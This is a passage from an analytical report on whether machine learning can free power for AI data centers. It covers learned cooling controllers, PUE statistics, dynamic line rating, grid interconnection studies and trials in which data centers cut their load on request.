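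Every five minutes, the controller reads 50 measurements and generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the equipment's fixed limits. Ten small neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predict 24 other quantities, such as water temperatures, that have to stay within bounds. The controller throws out the combinations likely to break a bound and scores the rest:

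**score = average of the ten energy predictions + their standard deviation**

The controller normally picks the setting with the lowest score. The second term in the score penalizes settings on which the networks disagree, usually because their training data contains few examples of those settings. About 5% of the time, the controller instead tries a promising setting on which the networks disagree, to collect data they can learn from. The networks retrain every day on the new data.

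Getting this to work took a lot of human effort. The plants' old records came from fixed rules that rarely varied the settings, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load without using the settings. The team picked the inputs by hand and tested the networks against a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers knew to be true. They also excluded the old records from training, although these were about ten times larger than the data from the controller's own operation. They used a handwritten rule to choose how many chillers to run. Luo and colleagues say that the engineering needed at each new site is an obstacle to wider use.

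The controller and Trane's rules ran each plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and load. Over three months at each site, the controller reduced the plant's energy use by 9% at the university and 13% at the complex. Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, so the savings at an ordinary plant might be larger.

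The work by Luo and colleagues is the best evidence of what learned control adds to competent engineering, because both methods ran the same plant in the same season. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts it as a real test of reinforcement learning but notes that it consists of two experiments, not a long-term deployment. The survey doesn't count Google's own data-center controller as reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source for it, although Luo and colleagues call their algorithm similar to that controller.

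### Newer results

Few measurements from working data centers have appeared since then. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported energy savings of 14–21% from a production data center, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization*. Their controller used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of experimenting on the plant. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, puts the savings from an earlier learned controller in the low double digits, compared with settings chosen by hand. It also criticizes researchers who build forecasting models for seldom calculating how much energy the forecasts save.

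*Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the Uptime Institute's annual survey of more than 800 owners and operators, found that the few organizations with experience of specialized AI don't want to give away an advantage by sharing their results. It also found that only 31% of operators would let a well-trained AI adjust cooling settings and similar controls within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier.

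It therefore seems reasonable to expect a plant that is already well run to save 10–20% of its cooling energy. Google's figures of 30% and 40% are possible, but they come from the company's own announcements. It is less certain how much of the 10–20% depends on machine learning. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* points out that researchers have hardly tried classical optimization, a standard engineering tool, on data-center cooling. If classical optimization can achieve most of the same savings, machine learning adds less than the trials suggest.

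### Current PUE figures

The room for improvement depends on the site. The average PUE in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues is 1.52 and has barely changed in seven years. It fell from 2.5 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 as operators adopted cheap measures such as warmer supply air, better fans and barriers between hot and cold aisles. Since then, most of the improvement has come from new buildings, while strong demand has kept old ones open.

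That average gives a small company's server building the same weight as a giant campus. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) also gives an average weighted by size, which better reflects the facilities where AI chips run.

| What the figure covers | Average PUE | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the 2026 survey | 1.52 | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Each respondent's largest site, 2026 | 1.45 | Donnellan and colleagues |
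| All sites, weighted by capacity, 2026 | 1.36 | Uptime Institute |
| Recent sites with efficient designs and a suitable climate | 1.3 or lower | Donnellan and colleagues |
| Google's fleet, 2025 | 1.09 | Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* |

Other operators besides Google are efficient too. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a white paper on the website of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, compares thirteen of the twenty largest operators on PUE and water use together. Meta ranks first, followed by Amazon Web Services, which paid for the research but had no say in the analysis. Water use belongs in the comparison because evaporating more water often lowers PUE. A controller that minimizes only electricity use may therefore use more water, which some towns won't allow.

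PUE can also improve without saving any energy. If an operator lets the server rooms get warmer, the cooling plant uses less power, but the fans inside the servers may use more. Those fans count as computing equipment, so PUE falls even if total power use stays the same.

### The ceiling on a 100 MW connection

The number of chips a site can run depends on its peak PUE, not on these averages. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.4, the computing equipment gets 71 MW of a 100 MW connection. The table shows the effect of better control, assuming the same savings in the hottest hour of the year. Nobody has published how much of the peak overhead is cooling, so the table uses both 37.5%, which Google's 2016 figures imply, and 75%, which may be more accurate for a site with all its chillers running.

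| Saving in the hottest hour | Peak PUE | Power for computing | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.40 | 71.4 MW | – |
| 10% of cooling, if cooling is 75% of the overhead | 1.37 | 73.0 MW | 2% |
| 40% of cooling, if cooling is 37.5% of the overhead | 1.34 | 74.6 MW | 4% |
| 40% of cooling, if cooling is 75% of the overhead | 1.28 | 78.1 MW | 9% |
| All overhead | 1.00 | 100 MW | 40% |

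The 9% case combines Google's highest reported saving with a large share for cooling, and assumes the saving is just as large in extreme heat. If a 100 MW site performs 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day run, this case would add about 5 × 10^25. The 10% saving is closer to what Luo and colleagues measured and would add about 1.2 × 10^25. No site can reach the last row, because transformers and power supplies always lose some electricity and pumps need some to run.

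The type of chiller can matter more than the controller, since air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ by a factor of two, which is more than any saving reported for learned control.

### The hottest afternoon

Learned controllers save the least energy when cooling demand is highest. An early example is Gao's data, in which warming the water lowered PUE while the towers worked alone but made no difference on summer days when the chillers were on, because the plant starts its chillers only after the towers have reached their maximum. Luo and colleagues found larger savings in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather and at high load. They suggest that the controller has few choices when the plant is near its maximum capacity. One of the tricks that impressed Google's operators was using cold winter weather to make colder water than usual.

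Power saved in mild weather can't support additional chips that run all year, because the cooling plant needs that power in July. An operator willing to slow some chips on hot afternoons could use the spare power, but the controller would supply little of it. Suppose the site with 71.4 MW of computing equipment has a PUE of 1.15 on a spring day. It draws 82 MW, which leaves 18 MW of its connection unused even without better controls. A learned controller that lowers PUE to 1.10 frees another 3.6 MW, about a sixth of the total spare power.

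Another difficulty is that, for safety, both Google's system and the one that Luo and colleagues tested return control to the ordinary rules when something goes wrong. If that happened on the hottest day at a site whose owner had used the AI's savings to run more chips, the site would draw more power than its connection allows. A careful owner would plan for the power that the ordinary rules need, which would leave none of the AI's savings for extra chips. The servers could instead slow down automatically whenever the controller drops out. That is feasible, but only 31% of operators would trust an AI even with the settings.

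### Liquid cooling and warmer water

Changes to cooling equipment also help on the hottest day. Liquid carries far more heat than the same volume of air, and AI servers increasingly need liquid cooling because each rack draws so much power. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 24% of operators had at least some racks of 30 kilowatts or more, up from 19% a year earlier.

Liquid cooling saves the most energy when the liquid is warm, because water hotter than the outside air can release its heat outdoors without a compressor. If the servers need water at 10°C, the plant must run chillers for much of the year in most places. Fans and pumps are enough for servers that can use water at 45°C, even on a 38°C afternoon, so the plant can keep its chillers off or be built without them.

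Donnellan and colleagues expect warm liquid cooling to lower the industry's PUE in the longer term. For now, cooling without chillers isn't practical in every climate, and much of the new data-center construction is in deserts and the subtropics.

More efficient equipment leaves less power for a controller to save. If new hardware lowered the peak PUE of the 100 MW site to 1.2 and cooling still made up 75% of the overhead, a controller that saved 10% of the cooling power would add only about 1 MW for computing, and one that saved 40% would add 4.4 MW. A site without chillers also has fewer settings that could be wrong.

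The savings percentages may not carry over to liquid-cooled data centers. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers have often tested learned controllers on air-cooled sites and not on supercomputers cooled with warm water. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, offers some evidence. Compared with standard rules, a learned controller for the liquid flowing to groups of servers cut cooling power by 10% at the servers and 8% at the cooling towers, and it kept temperatures in the ideal range about as often. A version that couldn't adjust the valves saved 13% at the servers, but the time in the ideal range fell from 77% to 65%. When a learned controller ran only the towers, they used 4% more power than under the rules.

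### Cooling channels designed by AI

AI can also help design the cooling hardware. In September 2025 Microsoft announced lab tests of microfluidic cooling, in which liquid runs through channels about as wide as a human hair, etched into the back of the chip. Bolgar explains in *AI chips are getting hotter*, on Microsoft's website, that this brings the coolant to the source of the heat. Microsoft worked with the Swiss startup Corintis and used AI to optimize the channel pattern, which resembles the veins of a leaf.

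Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) reports that microfluidic channels removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and reduced the maximum temperature rise inside a graphics chip by 65%. A smaller rise allows warmer coolant. For example, if a chip must stay below 90°C and runs 50°C hotter than its coolant with a cold plate, the coolant can be no warmer than 40°C. With a 65% smaller rise, the chip would be 17.5°C hotter than the coolant, which could then be as warm as 72°C. This is close to the 70°C limit that Slashdot's *Microsoft Brings Microfluidics To Datacenter Cooling With 3X Performance Gain* gives for Microsoft's system, and water that warm would not need a chiller anywhere on Earth.

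These are Microsoft's own lab results, and Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s In-Chip Microfluidics Technology Resets the Limits of AI Cooling* lists mass production, common standards and reliability as unsolved problems. A leak or blocked channel inside a chip would be much harder to repair than a faulty cold plate. Microsoft also hasn't published how much of the improvement came from the AI-drawn pattern and how much from simply putting channels in the chip, which people could have done without AI by using a simpler pattern.

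Microsoft is interested in microfluidics mainly as a way to improve chips, rather than to lower PUE. Bolgar writes that today's cooling will limit progress in chips within a few years, and Data Center Frontier expects microfluidics to allow hotter chips that are stacked or packed more closely. Such chips might be faster, but each would use more electricity, so a site that has reached the limit of its grid connection could run fewer of them. For that site, the benefit of microfluidics would be doing without chillers, which cold plates with warm water can already achieve in many climates.

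## Machine learning and the power grid

Better cooling frees a few megawatts at a 100 MW data center. The US grid carries several thousand times as much power as such a site draws, so even a small improvement to the grid could free more. But the extra power adds computing only once it reaches a data center, and the argument's third premise requires that to happen within a few years.

### What a grid operator does

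A grid operator decides which power plants run. Each day, it forecasts the next day's demand, collects the plants' offers and works out the cheapest schedule that meets demand without overloading any line. On the day itself, it adjusts the schedule as demand and the weather change.

This is difficult because electricity spreads over every path between a plant and its customers, so a plant can overload a distant line. To prevent that, the operator turns down a cheap plant on one side of that line and turns up a more expensive one on the other. It also leaves enough spare capacity on the lines for the grid to keep working after the sudden loss of any one line or plant.

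A new power plant or large data center changes power flows across the grid. Before it may connect, the grid operator or local utility runs an interconnection study, which simulates the network with the new connection added. If the simulation shows an overload, someone has to pay for an upgrade and build it.

Machine learning could help to estimate how much a line can carry, calculate the schedule faster, or shorten the studies.

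### The heat balance of a line

Current heats a power line because the metal resists it. A line that gets too hot sags toward the trees below, and the heat can weaken the metal permanently. At a steady temperature, the heat going in equals the heat going out:

**current² × resistance + heat from the sun = heat lost to the air + heat radiated away**

The line's rating is the current at which this balance holds at the highest safe temperature:

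**rating = √((heat lost to the air + heat radiated away − heat from the sun) / resistance)**

A power line can carry more current on a cool, windy day because wind and cold air carry away more of its heat. Operators have traditionally ignored this and used a static rating. Kim, Dvorkin and Kim (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM* that a static rating assumes hot weather and little wind at all times, which leaves much of the line's capacity unused.

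Dynamic line rating uses the actual weather instead of static assumptions. Sensors measure the line's temperature, its sag or the wind around it, and a computer repeatedly recalculates the heat balance through the day. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *AI for energy optimisation* (2025) that lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their static maximum rating for about 90% of the year. Because heating rises with the square of the current, carrying this extra current takes 44–69% more net cooling than the static rating assumes. Sensors also make the grid safer because the weather is occasionally worse than assumed.

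None of this requires machine learning. Some of the gain will also come from existing regulations. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between US states, requires operators to adjust their ratings for air temperature. These ratings are less accurate than full dynamic ratings because they leave out wind and sunshine.

### What learned forecasts add

Grid operators need a forecast of each line's rating to set the next day's schedule, because sensors measure only current wind. Early methods put weather forecasts into the line's heat-balance equation. Later methods used models trained on past ratings, usually for one line at a time. Kim and colleagues built a neural network that forecasts the ratings of all the lines in a grid together. It links lines that meet at the same substation, so it can learn from the weather around neighboring lines.

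The network predicts a range of ratings instead of a single number. For each chosen quantile Q, a number between 0 and 1, training penalizes errors as follows:

**penalty = Q × shortfall, if the forecast is too low**

**penalty = (1 − Q) × excess, if the forecast is too high**

With Q at 0.05, the penalty is 95 points for a forecast that is 100 MW too high and 5 points for one that is 100 MW too low. The network therefore learns to forecast a rating that the real one should exceed about 95% of the time. An operator willing to take more risk can use a higher quantile.

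Kim and colleagues tested the forecasts on a synthetic model of the Texas grid. They used the forecasts to schedule the plants a day ahead, then simulated the corrections that the true ratings and demand would have required. The new forecasts were more accurate than the existing methods tested and lowered operating costs, and the simulated grid wasted less renewable power than it did with static ratings. The static ratings overstated the lines' true capacity about as often as cautious forecasts did, so they were no safer despite the higher operating costs.

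This result concerns the cost of running the grid, but a data center needs permission to connect to it. The engineers who grant that permission plan years ahead, too early for weather forecasts to help, and they have to allow for hot, still afternoons, when dynamic line rating adds the least capacity. The technique can replace an upgrade where the line is needed most in weather that also cools it. For example, the Norwegian grid company Arva saved €30 million by using it to connect a wind farm without upgrading a line, according to the IEA. The wind that drives the turbines also cools the line. A data center draws power whether or not the wind blows, so it could use such a line only if it agreed to draw less at certain hours.

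### The IEA's 175 gigawatts

The IEA estimates on its summary page *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* that AI could unlock up to 175 GW of extra transmission capacity in existing lines. According to an article by the page's authors in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, this could exceed the growth in data centers' power needs to 2030.

The full chapter qualifies this, giving a range of 115–175 GW and attributing it to dynamic line rating, which "does not necessarily rely on AI". In this case, AI advises on how to use the extra capacity, for example whether to rely on it or build a new line.

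The IEA doesn't show how it calculated the range of 115–175 GW, but it appears to have applied the typical gain of 20–30% to about 580 GW of lines it thought worth equipping, since 115 GW is 20% of about 580 GW and 175 GW is 30% of nearly the same number. The cost it gives for equivalent new lines, $35–52 billion, is also about $300 million per gigawatt at both ends of the range.

The chapter doesn't state what share of the world's lines those 580 GW represent. Its estimates of AI's effects by 2035 generally assume widespread adoption. They count only existing applications, but assume that companies overcome most obstacles to using them, such as missing data and incompatible standards. The IEA calls this ambitious.

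Sensors for dynamic line rating cost a few hundred thousand dollars per line, and PPL, a utility in Pennsylvania, saved $65 million in one year by avoiding congestion on a single line. Yet most grid operators have been slow to use them. The IEA blames a cautious culture and regulations that give utilities little reason to get more capacity from their existing lines.

Even with full adoption, comparing 175 GW with data-center growth is misleading, because the capacity of different transmission lines doesn't add up to the power they can deliver. The IEA expects the world's data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, as Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports. The increase is an average of 53 GW, well below 175 GW. But if power has to cross five full lines to reach a data center, all five need another gigawatt of capacity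 before the data center can draw one more gigawatt. A line also generates no power, so a plant at the other end must have power to spare.

Extra line capacity in India can't supply a data center in Virginia. Projections for 2030 from the IEA and from Smith and colleagues imply that the United States will use about 17% of the world's electricity. If it also had 17% of the extra line capacity, it would have 20–30 GW, much of it far from any data center.

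However, the bottlenecks are in only a few places. RTE, the French grid operator, estimates that putting sensors on just 20 of its lines would capture the full benefit. If a bottleneck lies between a half-used power plant and a data center, a cheap set of sensors could be worth a great deal to the data center.

### Calculating the schedule faster

The calculation behind the schedule is called optimal power flow. In simplified form, it is:

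**minimize the total cost of generation, subject to:**

- generation equals demand at every moment
- every plant stays within its limits
- the flow on every line stays within its rating

The equations for real flows are nonlinear, which makes them slow to solve on a large network, so operators often use a linear approximation and check the result. Deciding which plants to switch on is even harder. For 100 plants there are about 10^30 combinations of on and off in a single hour, so conventional solvers need methods that avoid trying them all.

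A neural network can learn from thousands of cases already solved by a conventional solver, and then produce a schedule for a new demand forecast almost at once. But the schedule is only approximately right, and one that puts a power line even slightly over its limit is useless. Penalizing violations during training makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. A safer method passes the network's schedule to a conventional solver, which searches for the nearest one that respects every limit. Alternatively, the network can predict which few limits will matter, so that the solver has a smaller problem, and a final check covers the limits it left out. Both methods use up some of the time saved.

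Grid operators don't seem to rely on learned models for this yet. In a survey of operators from 13 countries, the IEA found that 23% used AI in real-time operations, compared with 54% in planning the grid's development and nearly 70% in maintenance and operation planning. Those who used it in real time did so mainly to forecast demand, generation and imbalances between them. The IEA says that operators still run the grid in real time with conventional tools and human judgment, and that AI systems often disregard physical laws. Regulations are another obstacle, because operators have to document the reasons for their decisions and current AI systems can't adequately explain their outputs.

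Grid calculations can be sped up without machine learning. Elia, the Belgian grid operator, runs its planning calculations on graphics processors, which solve the same equations faster.

Using machine learning to schedule generators would mostly save fuel, and cheaper electricity does little for AI training. It might also let a grid operator test more possible failures in the time available and so run power lines closer to their limits, but that benefit is hard to quantify in megawatts.

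Maintenance may matter more. AI can predict from sensor readings when a part will fail. The IEA calculates that keeping all power plants open four years longer would postpone the retirement of 435 GW of capacity by 2035, including 170 GW of coal and 60 GW of gas. These plants already have the grid connections that data centers lack. But the four years are an assumption, and owners also retire plants because they lose money or break emission rules, which better maintenance can't always fix.

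### How software shortens a connection study

An interconnection study starts with a model of the network as expected when the new plants open, including the plants ahead of them in line. Engineers add the new group of plants and calculate the power flows, first with everything working and then with individual lines or plants out of service. Where a line overloads, they choose an upgrade, add it to the model and run the calculation again until no overloads remain. Then they divide the cost among the plants. If a developer withdraws, the engineers have to repeat the study, and the remaining developers may have to pay its share, which may lead some of them to withdraw too.

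Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, reviewed how the seven main US grid operators handle these studies. They wrote it for Advanced Energy United, a trade group whose members want faster connections. The largest time savings they report were at SPP, which runs the grid in the Great Plains, and its neighbor MISO.

| Operator | Task | Before | With automation |
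|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | Processing one application | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| SPP | Building the network models | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| MISO | First phase of the study | More than 2 years | About 90 days |

Both operators use SUGAR, a program from the company Pearl Street. At MISO it gathers the input data, builds the models, calculates the flows and chooses upgrades according to rules that MISO's engineers wrote in advance. This is ordinary automation, which doesn't require learning from data, so the savings are weak evidence for what AI adds.

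AI has a clearer role at PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. In April 2025, PJM announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project from Google's research laboratory X, on tools for planning new connections. The tools' first task is to check applications for errors and missing information. Campbell and colleagues say the tools include AI agents, which plan and carry out work over several steps. An agent that reads documents written by developers probably depends on a language model, so it wouldn't count as a physics-restricted AI. A physics-restricted AI couldn't handle the paperwork that causes much of the delay in a connection study.

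The early speed gains haven't yet produced faster connections. Campbell and colleagues find "not yet strong evidence" that plants are getting through the process sooner. At MISO, the automated first phase gives only rough estimates of upgrade costs, which the owners of the lines have to check later. Developers must still use these estimates to decide whether to pay a deposit or withdraw. MISO aims to complete the whole process in a year, but it has taken three to four, and MISO postponed its schedule again every month in the first half of 2026.

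### Plants and data centers wait in different lines

These studies cover power plants. Data centers apply for connections through a separate process, often at the local utility, so faster plant studies help them only by bringing new supply sooner. Headlines about connection queues often combine power plants and data centers. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* includes wind farms, batteries and data centers in its figure of 2,500 GW of stalled projects worldwide.

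The IEA also estimates that better use of existing grids could let 1,200–1,600 GW of these projects connect. More than half of that depends on agreements that let the operator limit a project's use of the grid at certain times. The remaining 450–700 GW would come from dynamic line rating and other equipment that lets existing lines carry more power. The total measures the capacity of waiting projects, so it can't be added to the 175 GW of line capacity, and it doesn't show how much power data centers would get.

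Some grid operators now study a power plant and a data center together. SPP offers a faster study outside the main queue for a plant that serves a nearby large user, as long as the plant's output never exceeds that user's demand. MISO has planned a similar process for plants that send no power into the grid, limited to ten requests per quarter. These rule changes could save developers more time than any software.

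In Texas, by contrast, requests from large users might slow the plant studies, because both need the same engineers and network models. Automation there could help both groups just by freeing up staff.

### PJM's record

PJM is the best test of whether faster studies lead to more power. In 2022, with more than 2,700 projects waiting, it stopped reviewing new requests and changed its process. It began studying projects in groups, required larger deposits and proof that developers controlled their sites, and hired more staff. It did not accept new projects into the regular process again until 2026.

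The first group of projects from the backlog began its studies in January 2024 and finished about 20 months later, in September 2025. According to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), the three phases of the main studies averaged 120, 183 and 152 days, or 455 days for a project that completed all three. That is much shorter than MISO's three to four years.

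The second group's first two phases took 117 and 185 days, almost the same as before. But PJM studied 450 projects in the first phase, up from 306, and 270 in the second, up from 216. The new software and staff therefore let PJM handle more projects in about the same time, but did not get developers their answers sooner.

PJM's backlog fell from about 200 GW in 2023 to 29.7 GW in February 2026, and PJM counts more than 170 GW as processed. Most of the drop probably came from developers withdrawing projects. Campbell and colleagues report that 151 GW of projects withdrew in 2024 and 2025 before reaching an agreement. Of the 306 projects that began the first group's studies, only 130 reached the last phase. Those that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the process.

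A withdrawal can be useful if it removes a project that nobody would have built. SPP has evaluated 340 GW of projects since 2022, about six times its grid's peak demand, so many of them were surely speculative. But Campbell and colleagues doubt that only the weakest projects withdraw, because some developers are less able to bear the uncertainty.

About 54 GW of projects have completed PJM's studies, and their developers have signed connection agreements or received offers. PJM expects data-center demand to grow by less than that, about 30 GW, between 2025 and 2030. However, wind and solar plants produce well below their maximum most of the time and, more seriously, many of the projects still lack permits, sites or equipment. MISO has another 75.6 GW of projects with signed agreements that have yet to start operating. Faster studies would therefore no longer help about 130 GW of projects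 on two of the country's largest grids.

### After the study

After signing an agreement, a developer still has to raise money, get permits, buy equipment, build the plant and test it. The owner of the nearby power lines may also have to upgrade them.

Software for studying grid connections addresses few of the causes of delay that PJM and MISO report. At PJM, permits accounted for 29% of changes to projects' construction dates from 2023 to 2025, supply chains for 23% and testing for 9%. Other problems on the developer's side accounted for 28%, and other problems on the line owner's side for 11%. At MISO, line owners caused about 40% of delays and supply chains only 8%, though the two operators may classify delays differently.

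Developers often wait longer for a transformer or gas turbine than for the interconnection study. Orders for turbines to power data centers rose by 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business, so developers who order now face more competition. New transmission lines take even longer. MISO and SPP have jointly planned five that should allow 28.6 GW of new plants to connect near their shared border, but the lines won't enter service until 2031 to 2034.

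AI might speed up permitting. The IEA describes a US project that trains AI tools on more than 28,000 documents from environmental reviews, which is another task for a language model. Local opposition is harder to address with AI. At least 30% of large US wind and solar projects between 2018 and 2023 ended during permitting, mostly because of local rules and opposition from residents.

### Whether earlier answers speed up the rest

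Defenders of faster studies can reply that the later steps depend on them. A bank won't lend to a plant whose connection might cost $10 million or $100 million, and a developer without a loan can't pay the deposit on a turbine. If the study finishes a year earlier, the developer can order the turbine a year earlier. Campbell and colleagues argue similarly that grid operators can't fix supply chains but can help developers deal with them by removing uncertainty.

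There is some evidence for this. About 11% of the delays at MISO came from problems with contracts to sell the plant's power, which developers often have to renegotiate because the terms go out of date during the wait for a connection. At PJM, some developers on a fast track learned that connecting would cost $90 million or more, and one faced a bill of $1.3 billion. Knowing the cost earlier would have let them move or redesign their projects sooner.

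The reply is stronger for a single plant than for the whole industry. If turbine factories are full until 2029, a developer who orders earlier takes a turbine that would have gone to someone else, and the total number of new plants stays the same. That number could grow in the longer run if firmer orders persuade manufacturers to expand.

Certainty about the answers also depends more on building lines than on calculating faster. Connection costs for PJM's second group of projects fell by $8.7 billion between phases, largely because PJM included upgrades it had already planned for the whole region. SPP is going further with a process that plans the lines first and charges each new plant a fixed fee per megawatt. It expects the time from the close of applications to a signed agreement to be 180 days, compared with at least 12 months under its old process. Neither PJM's change nor SPP's requires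 machine learning.

### Gigawatts and years

Dynamic line rating might provide 20–30 GW of extra line capacity in the United States by 2035. If data centers get a third of it, in line with their share of demand growth, they gain 7–10 GW. If a quarter of that gain is attributed to learned forecasts, machine learning contributes roughly 2 GW. Both shares are assumptions, and the one-third share is generous because it assumes that a power plant and a clear transmission path are always available to make use of the extra line capacity.

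Developers in PJM's first group have taken 14.1 GW to final agreements. Suppose better software for connection studies brought a group like this forward by six months, developers built half of it, and data centers got a third of the resulting power. Data centers would then have about 2.4 GW six months sooner. If the rest of the country gained as much as PJM, the total would be nearly 5 GW. The gain is temporary because the same plants would have opened anyway.

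| Use of software on the grid | Power for US data centers | When | Part due to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | 0–10 GW, though not in every hour | Gradually, up to 2035 | 0–2.5 GW |
| Faster schedules | Close to zero | – | Close to zero |
| Faster connection studies | 0–5 GW, six months early | From about 2029 | 0–1 GW |

The low ends are realistic, because utilities adopt new methods slowly and equipment may delay the plants anyway. Machine learning on the grid seems unlikely to give US data centers more than about 1 GW of extra power before 2030. A 100-day training run using all of that power could perform 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP, but 1 GW is less than 1% of the 148 GW of grid connections that Smith and colleagues expect data centers to need by 2030.

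## Data centers that cut their load on request

Better software may add only a little capacity to the grid, but much of the existing capacity sits idle for most of the year. A data center could use that capacity by agreeing to draw less power in the few hours when other customers need it most. This load flexibility could bring data centers more power before 2030 than better line ratings or faster connection studies. AI's contribution is harder to estimate, because batteries, generators and contracts can provide most of the same flexibility.

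### A grid built for a few hours

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, which may occur on one hot afternoon in several years. The Duke University study *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand on large US grids is 53% of peak demand.

A connection study usually assumes that a data center will draw its full load when the grid is most strained, so the applicant may have to wait for an upgrade even if the existing equipment could serve it for the rest of the year. Some utilities report waits of seven to ten years. A data center that promises to cut its draw when the grid is most strained may not need the upgrade, or may be able to connect while the utility builds it. Engineers call this a non-firm connection. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, a data center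 can't be large, connect quickly and have guaranteed power all at once.

### The 76 GW estimate

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new load the grid could take on these terms. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 on 22 grids that serve 95% of US peak load, and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total exceeded the grid's highest demand for that season in the nine years, the new load had to give up the excess. They measured the sacrifice as:

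**curtailment rate = energy cut in a year / energy the new load would use at full power all year**

Suppose a grid's record demand is 100 GW and the new load is 10 GW. When other customers use 88 GW, the new load gets its full 10 GW. When they use 93 GW, it gets 7 GW, a cut of 30%. When they use 100 GW, matching the record, it gets nothing.

The team then looked for the size of load at which the cuts averaged a chosen share of its energy.

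| Energy cut per year | New load the grids could take | Hours per year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

For the first row, Norris and colleagues found 85 hours of mostly partial cuts, averaging 1.7 hours each. The average cut was about a quarter of the new load, but in 12 of the 85 hours it was more than half. People often misdescribe this row as 22 hours without power, because 0.25% of a year is 22 hours.

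The study left out the transmission network, so the 76 GW is not an estimate of how much load could connect. A data center could stay within its region's total and still overload the local substation. The study also left out how fast power plants can change their output and how much reserve they must keep for breakdowns. But operators plan for somewhat more than the highest demand they have seen, so the true headroom may be larger in some places.

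The headroom also shrinks as other demand grows. PJM's share of the 76 GW is 13 GW. A 1% cut would raise that share to 24 GW, still less than the 30 GW by which PJM expects data-center demand to grow. Ostrovsky repeats the 76 GW figure but adds that data centers would already be cutting their load if it were easy.

The estimate also doesn't cover what happens when a data center fails to cut its load as agreed. If it fails to do so during the hour of record demand, the grid operator has to disconnect other customers.

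### The Phoenix trial

The best-documented test took place in May 2025 on 256 Nvidia A100 chips at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how software from the startup Emerald AI cut the chips' power by 25% for three hours on each of two days, when local demand was near its peak. The local utilities set the target and required the power to fall and rise gradually over 15 minutes, with no surge afterwards as jobs caught up.

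Each job has a tag that limits how much the software may slow it down over a period of three to six hours. The strictest tag allows no slowdown, and the others allow up to 10%, 25% or 50%. To save power, the software can lower the power limit on a job's chips, give the job fewer chips, or save its progress and pause it. A trained model predicts how each choice would affect power and speed, and the software picks a combination that meets the power target within the tags' limits. One version slows the most flexible jobs first so that fewer jobs are affected, while another spreads the slowdown over all the flexible jobs.

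In 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job slowed by more than its tag allowed. But the tags were generous, allowing every job that trained a model from scratch to slow by up to 50%, though most jobs that answered user requests had the strictest tag. The trial shows that software can hit a power target precisely, but not that paying customers would accept the slowdown.

The trial was also tiny. Its 256 chips draw about 0.1 MW at 400 watts each, and the chips in a 1 GW data center draw about 4,000 times as much. The team measured power at the chips instead of at the building's grid connection, and tested each job beforehand to learn how it would respond. Most of the authors work for Emerald AI, although Nvidia, a Phoenix utility and EPRI also took part.

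Colangelo and colleagues cite up to 100 GW of new capacity if data centers cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The Duke study gives a similar figure, 98 GW, but there 25% is the average cut over 177 hours. In 71 of those hours the new load has to be cut by more, so a 25% cut wouldn't make room for all 98 GW.

### Later trials and Google's agreements

Among the large companies, Google has been cutting its data centers' load on request the longest. By 2023, its data centers had put off non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the US Southeast, Europe and Taiwan. Google also wants to move work between regions, which the Phoenix trial did not test. User requests are the work best suited to moving, since another data center with spare chips can answer them.

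Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) cite newer examples in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, including a trial with the UK's National Grid, the Aurora data center in Manassas, Virginia, and 1 GW of flexible demand at Google. They judge that, as of August 2026, gigawatt-scale flexibility was more often under contract or still being set up than proven in operation.

### Chips that work in step

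Training a large model is harder to slow than a collection of small jobs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips. In each step of such a run, every chip processes its share of the data and then waits until all the chips have exchanged results. If the software slows a quarter of the chips to half speed, the whole run drops to half speed. Slowing every chip by an eighth reduces their combined speed by the same amount, but the run loses only an eighth of its speed.

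To cut the power used by a training run, an operator can slow every chip evenly, remove whole groups of chips from the run, or stop it altogether. In the Phoenix trial, training from scratch lost more speed at intermediate power limits than answering requests or fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. The largest training job there used 64 chips, so the trial is weak evidence about runs that use tens of thousands.

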